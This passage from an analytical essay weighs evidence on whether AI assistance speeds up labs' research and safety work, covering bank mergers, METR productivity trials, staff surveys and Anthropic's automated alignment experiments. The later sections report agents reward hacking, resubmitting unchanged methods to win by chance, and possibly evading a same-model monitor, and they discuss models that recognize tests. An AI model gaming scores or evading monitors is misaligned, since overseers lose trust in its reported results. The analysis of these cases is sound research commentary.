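Zollo's conclusion that a bank with enough written tools avoids the problem holds for a bank with average experience (third row). But the estimate is still clearly negative for the most experienced banks (last row), even though they also tended to have the most tools. Zollo found no reliable sign that experience by itself improved results.

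Zollo suggests that writing things down helps because managers have to pool what each of them saw and explain why they think a step works. Varied experience may help because it discourages managers from treating the next merger as a repeat of the last. His example of this danger is Banc One, which had a strong record of moving acquired banks onto its own computer systems. When it bought a Colorado bank that was already changing systems, it attempted both changes at once, and a long period of instability followed.

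### Other explanations for the merger results

Zollo acknowledges that regression to the mean could explain part of the basic negative relationship. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, because luck rarely lasts. A stock return measures change, so a bank whose shares had risen after some lucky mergers could see them fall back even if its managers weren't overconfident. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the effect of experience as well, because luck averages out over a long record. The relationship should therefore weaken as mergers accumulate, but Zollo found that it got stronger.

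The timing of the ratings is a more serious problem. Managers rated all their mergers in 1996, up to ten years afterward, so Zollo doesn't know what they believed when they made the next deal. If a recent merger had gone badly, the earlier ones may have looked better by comparison. That would produce the same negative relationship even if nobody had been overconfident at the time. Zollo also only inferred confidence from the ratings.

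The sample is also effectively smaller than 167 mergers, because some of their three-year periods must overlap. A bank can have at most four separate three-year periods that begin within a single decade, so 29 banks can supply at most 116. A fall in a bank's share price during an overlap counts against more than one merger. Zollo says his results changed little when he controlled for the banks that bought most often, but he left those controls out of the reported model because they overlapped with what he wanted to measure.

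Finally, stock returns may be a poor measure of a merger's success. Zollo and Leshchinkskii (2000), in *Can Firms Learn to Acquire?*, found that investors' immediate reactions to a merger ignored the buyer's written knowledge, while longer-term returns reflected it and moved in line with the banks' accounts. This supports using a three-year measure. But interest rates, bad loans and much else also affect a bank's share price, so the near-zero correlation between managers' ratings and returns could mean either that managers judged their mergers badly or that the returns didn't accurately reflect how the mergers turned out.

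Other research on whether experience helps buyers in mergers is mixed. Zollo cites studies in which experienced buyers did better, one in which frequent buyers did worse, and one in which performance fell with early experience and later rose. His result is therefore good evidence that perceived success can be a bad guide to the next decision, but weaker evidence that overconfidence is the reason.

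### Learning from other people's good years

Organizations can also learn superstitiously from one another. *Superstitious learning and the credit crisis* (Pernell-Gallagher, 2016) followed 268 US banks from 1996 to 2007 to study why banks kept creating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), the bundles of debt whose collapse helped bring on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could see their competitors' share prices but not how much those competitors earned from CDOs. They created more CDOs when the shares of other recent issuers had done well and fewer when those shares had done badly, even though share prices were a poor guide to whether CDOs were profitable.

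As CDOs became more popular, the banks' learning became more one-sided. They grew more responsive to other issuers' good share-price performance, but not to bad performance. They never responded to other issuers' reported profits. But many banks had begun to tie pay to their share price, so a manager who copied competitors with rising shares may have wanted the same rise, without believing anything false about CDOs.

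An AI lab is in a similar position when it looks at its competitors. It can see that another lab uses AI heavily and releases impressive models, but not whether AI assistance made that lab's safety research more reliable. The impressive models are very little evidence of that.

### Lucky escapes

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed and let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but each of those shuttles had landed safely, and NASA had kept flying.

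In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people interpret near-misses, which they define as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager credit for luck. They rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, while ratings after a failure were significantly different.

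This is a case of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. The effect is well supported. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* records a successful 2023 replication of the classic 1988 experiment.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses change what people do next. Participants planned the daily operations of a vehicle and could look up estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

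Some of this could be rational, since surviving a danger is weak evidence that the danger is small, just as a clean year was weak evidence at Larkfield. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. A researcher could keep putting the chance of a grave flaw at 2 percent and still check less carefully after each month without problems.

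The effect depends on how people describe the event. In later work quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people take more risk when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. According to a guide from the workplace-health association AIHA, people who hear that good work prevented an accident take far fewer precautions than people who hear nothing, while those who hear that only luck prevented it take about as many. Even the alarming description therefore does not make people more careful.

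Suppose a tester finds, two days before release, that a lab's new model will help users break into computers. The AI-written tests had missed this, and she found it only because she happened to try an odd phrasing. If the lab records that its process caught the problem, its staff may come to trust the process more, when it would be more accurate to conclude that the tests failed and she got lucky.

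Outside experiments, near-misses do not always make people complacent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina after people there were warned, but the researchers found no sign that this false alarm made residents ignore the second.

### Getting better at the wrong method

An organization can also get stuck with a poor method while reading its results correctly. Suppose a team finds ten flaws a month with tests it writes by hand. It tries a new method for a month and finds only six, so it goes back to the old one. With half a year of practice, it would have found fifteen a month with the new method. A year later, the team has improved with the old method and finds twelve a month, which makes switching look even less attractive.

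This is a competency trap, a term from Levitt and March's 1988 article. It differs from superstitious learning because the team is right about which method works better today. It also differs from the hot stove effect, which depends on an unlucky first trial. Here, the first trial accurately showed how well the team could use the new method at the time.

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, explain why superstitious learning happens so often. Building skill improves an organization's immediate performance, but it reduces both the incentive to try new technologies and the ability to use them. They describe three kinds of myopia, which lead organizations to overlook the long run, effects outside their area of focus, and failures. Organizations also tend to promote managers associated with success, who then have the power to keep the old approach in place.

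In a lab, the trap could lead researchers to use AI too little or too much. Researchers who are very good at doing studies by hand may give up on an AI assistant before they learn to use it. Those who are very good at directing AI agents may neglect questions that agents handle badly, such as what "honest" should mean for a model that can tell when it is being tested. Their output would look excellent, but they would lose practice at this slower work.

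### How similar are AI labs?

Zollo expected superstitious learning to be worst for rare, complex decisions such as mergers. AI labs make small decisions, such as whether to accept code a model wrote, far more often. Their largest decisions are rarer than a busy bank's mergers, because a lab releases only a few major models a year and seldom hands a whole type of research to agents. Making a decision often helps only if people find out how it turned out. In Zollo's data, the banks with the most practice at mergers had the worst relationship between perceived success and later results.

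Labs are worse placed than banks because their tools change faster. A bank merger in 1994 still resembled one in 1988, while a lab may replace its best model within months. Zollo writes that Intel does not know exactly why its chip factories work so well, so it copies each new factory from the old ones, down to the color of the walls. A lab cannot do this if it wants the benefits of a new model. New models do give it varied experience, which seemed to protect the banks, but staff, software and research questions usually change at the same time. Levinthal and March point out that learning is difficult when several parts of an organization adapt at once and results are noisy. They suggest holding some parts still while others change, but this would slow down a lab that is racing its competitors.

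Incentives are probably worse in labs too. Zollo notes that managers have reason to see a merger as a success because so much money is at stake. A lab has the same reason, and unlike a bank judging a merger, it also sells what it is judging, so its revenue depends on people believing that its models do useful work. Safety researchers also have reasons to look for flaws, since many took the job because they worry about AI, and a hidden flaw could hurt them as well. It is unclear how much this offsets the commercial pressure.

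Labs have a large advantage over the banks because they can repeat their work. A bank can't undo a merger and try it again with different managers, but a lab can give the same research task to people with and without AI assistance, or run an agent on it a hundred times. The computing for Anthropic's agent project on supervising stronger models cost about $18,000, far less than the price of a bank. Labs can also log every instruction, edit and result, whereas Zollo had to rely on what managers remembered. With reruns and logs, a lab can remove much of the causal ambiguity the banks faced and find out what its AI assistance changed.

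Neither logs nor reruns remove outcome ambiguity, and many labs face more of it than the banks, which could at least check their share price after three years. A log shows how a model concluded that another model is honest, but the conclusion may still be wrong. If the model under test can recognize the test, a thousand reruns will only give the lab a precise estimate of how that model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

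## Can lab staff tell how much AI helps them?

An engineer who finishes a task in two hours with AI assistance can only guess how long the same task would have taken without it, which is called the counterfactual. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has measured how much AI changes the time software developers take and compared the result with what the developers believed.

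### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, which was usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. A large difference in average time between the tasks that allowed AI and those that didn't would therefore probably be due to the AI.

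According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. After months of experience, the developers' estimate was only four percentage points closer to the measured result.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent more time. It is clearer that the developers misjudged the effect, because even 2 percent more time is far from the 20 percent less they estimated. Experts in economics and machine learning were also wrong, having predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent.

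This trial is weak evidence of how much current models help, because it tested old models on large, mature projects. It matters here because the developers were in a good position to learn whether AI helped them. Their tasks were short, they recorded their own time, and they knew the code well. They still got the direction of the effect wrong, probably because no developer saw the same task done both with and without AI. A safety researcher judging how much AI helped with a six-month study has much less evidence to learn from.

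Nobody knows how typical an error of this size is. In 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. Subtracting 40 percentage points from every later survey would therefore be a mistake.

### A trial that lost its control group

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, including coding agents. METR has data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and that the 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

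These figures are easy to misread. METR writes the first as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, so a hasty reader could take it for a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that overstated the result as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, mainly because of a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer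 admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26 percent. If she keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, METR would measure 72 hours instead of 80, a saving of only 10 percent.

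There is some evidence that the missing tasks were of this kind. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6 percent speedup overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers may be able to tell which tasks AI helps with most, even if they can't tell how much it helps.

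METR's conclusion still rests partly on what developers told it. Their refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but the developers in the first trial believed AI was saving them a fifth of their time, so they would have had a reason to refuse too. The newer tools were better, and METR is probably right that they helped more. But the later trial can't show by how much, and measuring this gets harder as people come to depend on AI.

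Besides the selection problem, some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken them because they had worked on something else while an agent ran. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of times doesn't measure.

### Speed, value and overall progress

With the trial in trouble, surveys became more attractive because they are cheap and nobody has to give up AI. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. METR asked them to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies output, in terms of both speed and value. The median answer was 3 times when they were asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, when they were asked how much more valuable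 their work had become.

The answers can differ. Suppose a Larkfield researcher normally spends a 40-hour week on one analysis of safety tests. With AI, the analysis takes 20 hours, and she spends the other 20 building a dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, so her speed uplift is 3.5 times. But if the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the analysis, her value uplift is only 1.1 times. The speed figure is higher because it counts 100 hours of work that she would never have done by hand.

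Overall progress, the rate at which a lab's models improve, depends on computing power as well as people. If Larkfield can't finish its next model until a training run ends, a faster researcher may not get it done any sooner.

METR's own employees reported less value uplift than any other group in the survey. METR offers four possible explanations: employees may know about the earlier trial and have corrected their estimates toward the truth, they may have overcorrected, their tasks may differ from other people's, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI is especially valuable. METR leans weakly toward the first, but the survey can't show which is right. If it is the first, then hearing about one careful experiment can improve people's judgment of how much AI helps them, but if employees overcorrected, the experiment led them from one unfounded belief to another.

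Some answers seem to have been too high. METR examined seven people who had answered ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down. This difference is a reason for caution about remembered gains, though the two groups did different work, so the results could both be right.

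The sample is also unrepresentative. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer a long survey about AI.

AI can estimate uplift too, though this has not helped much so far. In another study, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and judge how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures rest on the model's guesses about work that was never done without AI, and METR regards them as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gain is substantially lower.

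### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has published more of these estimates than most labs. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive because of it. The company noted that this reported productivity gain roughly matched a 67 percent rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day after its engineering teams adopted its coding agent, Claude Code.

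This match is weaker support than it seems, because engineers see how many changes they merge and may base their estimates on that number. They said that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If these shares apply to output, such new work made up 16 percent of everything they produced and accounts for almost half of the reported gain. Some was useful testing and documentation, and some was "nice-to-have" tools such as dashboards.

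In its reply to METR's first trial, Anthropic noted that its staff said they kept for themselves the kinds of tasks that seemed to slow METR's developers down, such as work on large, complicated and familiar projects. This is a fair reason to expect better results at Anthropic, but the evidence that its staff had learned to delegate the right tasks also came from the staff.

Later figures were higher. One system card reported a median estimate of 2 times and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to a thread that the forum user wunan quoted. A mean that far above the median implies that a few people gave very large answers. The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 drew on surveys of fewer than 20 people. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack for Claude Mythos Preview, and the median estimate was about 4 times.

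By October 2026 the number had tripled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff, voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The models had certainly improved, but the polls do not show how much of the increase came from that and how much from new kinds of tasks or fading memories of working by hand.

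METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long the tasks they now do with AI would take without it. The Larkfield researcher would have answered 3.5 to that question.

### Two estimates from outside

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected to the 4x figure because Anthropic had not explained what it meant. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he proposed a stricter question. If everyone at the company had to give up AI, how many times faster would they need to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as productive as it is now? He calls the answer "serial labor acceleration".

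His best guess was about 1.55, with low confidence, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. These are one outsider's judgments, and he offered no measurements to support them. His definition does show what someone would have to measure.

Greenblatt distinguishes making everyone at a company X times faster from hiring X times as many people, which is worth less. He also warns against inferring uplift from the share of work that AI does. If Claude writes 80 percent of a lab's code, that doesn't mean people can now do five times as much, because they still have to decide what the code should do and check that it does it, and coding was only part of their job.

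Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from something that Anthropic could count, its eightfold rise in merged code per person since the years 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked what this implies for the total value of a researcher's output, and used a standard formula from economics:

output = codeᵝ × other work¹⁻ᵝ

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. "Other work" includes thinking, writing and planning experiments. If other work stays the same while code multiplies by 8, output multiplies by 8ᵝ. With half of the time going to coding, that gives

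8^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent is there because additional code is worth less and less without more ideas to go with it. It also makes the answer depend heavily on β. The answer falls to 1.68 if researchers used to spend a quarter of their time coding, and rises to 4.76 if they spent three quarters. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, so the calculation also includes a guess.

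Kwa also varied the assumption about how easily code can substitute for other work, and the answer changed by no more than about 3 percent over a wide range. A more serious problem is that 8 times as many lines may not be 8 times as much useful code. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If AI-assisted code at Anthropic is equally verbose, the increase in useful code is 8/1.83, or about 4.4 times, and the formula gives 2.1.

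Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa gives the example of a web page that a METR colleague might build to show how a project's tasks are linked, and suggests that such code could be worth 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. If half of Anthropic's code is of this kind and is worth a tenth as much, this adjustment and the one for verbosity together reduce the 8-fold increase to about 2.4-fold. The uplift falls to 1.55, which is also Greenblatt's guess.

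Kwa doubts that the corrections are so large. Output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code, so a change in verbosity is unlikely to explain most of that rise. AI probably also helps with non-coding work, which he left out. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he says some of his colleagues disagree. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but he worries that they may write more code partly because it has become fun, an effect that is harder to quantify.

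### From faster researchers to faster progress

Greenblatt also estimated how such gains would affect overall progress. He assumes that research progress grows with labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, and that two thirds of the improvement in AI models comes from research and one third from using more computing power for training. If labor becomes 4 times as effective and computing power doesn't change, research goes about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55), and overall progress goes about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓).

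By the same formula, his guess of 1.55 corresponds to overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and Kwa's 2.83 to about 1.5 times as fast. The exponents are rough. Greenblatt thinks the one for labor could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.7, so a fourfold labor gain could make overall progress anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled overall progress. A lab could report that AI makes its staff 4 times as productive and still be below that threshold.

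METR examined overall progress directly between August and October 2026, with unusual access to Anthropic's records and staff. It judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a combined index of benchmark scores rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

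| Basis of the estimate | Period | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's survey of 132 staff | August 2025 | Self-reported productivity | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's poll of 130 staff | March 2026 | Self-reported output, without a clear public definition | 4 times |
| Greenblatt's guess for Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Value: equivalent speed-up of all staff without AI | 1.55 times |
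| Kwa's inference from merged code | April–June 2026 | Value of a researcher's output | 2.83 times by formula, about 2.5 as a best guess |
| Anthropic's informal polls, as told by Brinsa | October 2026 | Self-reported speed at one's own work | 12 times |
| METR's assessment | October 2026 | Overall progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes | 2 times |

Most of these numbers are compatible. An engineer can be 12 times faster at the tasks she now does while the company improves its models only twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for computing power and many experiments fail. Greenblatt's and Kwa's figures come closest to measuring the same thing and seem to disagree, although Kwa's is for a slightly later period.

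Anthropic's staff could not settle the question for METR either. According to Brinsa, they had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI made them quick to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Larkfield faced the same problem when its staff, computing power and AI use grew together. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". A lab that publicly acknowledges this uncertainty is not yet showing the false confidence of superstitious learning, regardless of how its staff answer polls.

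### Faster work, but how much more of it?

Researchers have begun to look for study designs that don't need a control group working without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone used AI, but people were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a trained model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. METR describes the study as a pilot of the method. The result shows that a better model can make people much faster at a task with an obvious score, but it doesn't show how they would have done without AI.

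A gain on one assigned task may not carry over to a whole job. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) contrasts the two and reports that models with higher scores did not get more of developers' real work done.

One reason may be that somebody has to check the extra code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made people more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An engineer who judged the agents by how fast she wrote code would miss the extra time her colleagues spent reviewing it.

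Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. The studies measured productivity in 187 different ways, but a typical study used only five.

Impressions can also fall while the tools improve. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68 to 26 percent. AI is unlikely to have become less than half as useful in a year. Different developers may have responded, or people may have stopped counting savings they had come to take for granted. A lab that tracked uplift with such a survey could conclude that its new model was worse than its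 old one.

By late 2026, AI probably makes most coding work faster, including at the labs, and staff can probably tell that it does. Their estimates of how much faster are unreliable, and are even weaker evidence of how much the extra speed is worth.

### Why none of these numbers measures correctness

Suppose AI assistance lets Larkfield finish 200 safety projects a year instead of 100, but raises the share with grave flaws from 1 to 2 percent. The lab would then produce four gravely flawed projects a year instead of one. Its speed uplift would be 2 times, the same as if all 200 projects were wrong, because speed uplift doesn't measure whether the work is correct.

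The other estimates have the same gap. In Kwa's formula, a merged line with a hidden flaw counts the same as any other line. Greenblatt's definition covers only productivity and explicitly excludes safety. METR's assessment of overall progress concerns how capable Anthropic's models are, and a lab could double its rate of progress in capabilities while its safety research got worse.

Asking staff how valuable AI is to their work gives a better measure of how much it helps, because wrong work is worth less than correct work. But a researcher can only account for the flaws she knows about. If she believes a flawed test for deception is sound, she will count it as valuable, and she may rate the AI more highly because it helped her produce the test quickly.

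In practice, gains in speed don't always come with gains in quality. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites an older study in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. Quality is still a problem with much stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

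In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, engineers said they gave Claude tasks whose results were easy to verify and kept those that required judgment. Their good experiences with Claude therefore come mostly from work they can check, and give them little reason to trust it on questions such as whether a new model is hiding its aims.

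## Does success on scored alignment tasks show that AI helps alignment?

Some alignment problems have a score that a computer can calculate within hours. For these, a lab can compare the scores of AI agents and people instead of asking its staff how much AI helps. Anthropic published two such experiments in 2026, in April and August, and Claude agents outscored human researchers in both.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

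If models come to know more than people do, people will have to train them with feedback that is partly wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation on a small scale. A small model, the weak teacher, labels examples, and a larger model, the strong student, learns from those labels. With a good training method, the student becomes more accurate than its teacher instead of copying the teacher's mistakes.

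In the April experiment, the student was about eight times the size of the teacher and had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score, called "performance gap recovered" or PGR, is

PGR = (student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

where each term is a model's performance on the task. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 65 percent using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 5/20, or 0.25. At a PGR of 1, the teacher's mistakes no longer cost anything.

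Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days on the problem, tuning four methods from earlier papers, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days. Each agent could train models, submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and read the other agents' findings. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

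Each agent received a different, deliberately vague hint about where to start, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these hints the agents quickly settled on similar ideas but still scored almost three times as high as the people.

If the two people worked eight hours a day, they worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, their time would have cost about $17,000, so the agents got a much higher score for a similar sum. But the people were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones, and no one in the experiment worked with Claude's help. The experiment therefore shows that agents can make progress on this problem by themselves, but it doesn't measure how much AI assistance adds to a researcher's work.

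### How far the methods carried over

Anthropic then applied two of the agents' best methods to new tasks, checking math answers and checking code. The better one reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

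In a harder test, the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic sells, using the company's own training systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. They also say that, more generally, the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

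The agents also engaged in reward hacking, raising the score without solving the problem. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the hacks, and agents found new ones after the team patched the old ones. Some methods that exploited patterns in the math and coding data even passed a usual safeguard, which is to test a method on examples that differ from the ones used to develop it. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

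If Anthropic had stopped at 0.97, it could easily have concluded that its agents had nearly solved weak-to-strong supervision. But in the same project it ran further tests that could have undercut that conclusion, and a disappointing result on one of them showed that the agents had not.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is broader. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to misbehave less, working on ten failures one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), revealing private information, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules).

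For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40 percent. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, it scores zero. The team also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

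Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure.

This is stronger evidence than the April result because the team built the further tests into the design. Agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. The team also kept an extra benchmark secret for each of the ten failures, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehavior for almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. Agents had to write up each method before seeing its result, so they could not make up a justification afterward.

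In one of the study's side experiments, agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, and their results did not generalize. So the success depended on having several different measures of the same failure, which people had already built for deception and jailbreaks. But a lab that wants to know whether a new model would behave well if it had much more power does not have three to five good benchmarks to give its agents.

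### Were the agents better than people?

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented it, but the researcher could not see the score and revise the idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

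Anthropic's summary reports that agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while people closed 20 percent. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure reflects the best method from each run. The summary also says that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal between 60 and 70 percent. One good researcher with a day and no feedback therefore came much closer to the agents' result than a comparison of 85 with 20 percent suggests.

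The agents' scores are also somewhat too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score will typically be about 8 points above the true value. The results on the secret benchmarks avoid this problem because the team did not use those benchmarks to pick the top-ranked method.

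The comparison still has some use. Agents can test 150 ideas in two days and people cannot, so part of the agents' advantage is real even if their individual ideas are no better. Chen and colleagues treat the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

They also looked for cheating and excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In two thirds of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the excluded attempts became a reported result. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it could have had the same blind spots. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, which may not be true of later models.

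### A test on one of Anthropic's own models

In the part of the study closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's solution needed only about 2,400 training examples.

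This result looks much better than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 in April. However, Petri guided the agent's search and also supplied the final score, whereas it had been a separate check for the small models. The agent also targeted the same ten failures that the audit measured, while Anthropic's own training has to prevent many others. The result shows that agents can quickly raise a frontier model's score on a known audit, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting model was nearly as well aligned as the released one.

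Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a model normally goes through. The methods may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Agents cannot work on a failure that is too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

The study's wording also became more cautious. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later version replaced "Reliably" with "Well-characterized". The first version also said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. The later version says that benchmarks chosen in advance determine this, which is more accurate because fallible people chose them. The researchers chose failures that had benchmarks partly because *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that people can miss errors in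 hard-to-check work.

### When the task is to find something new

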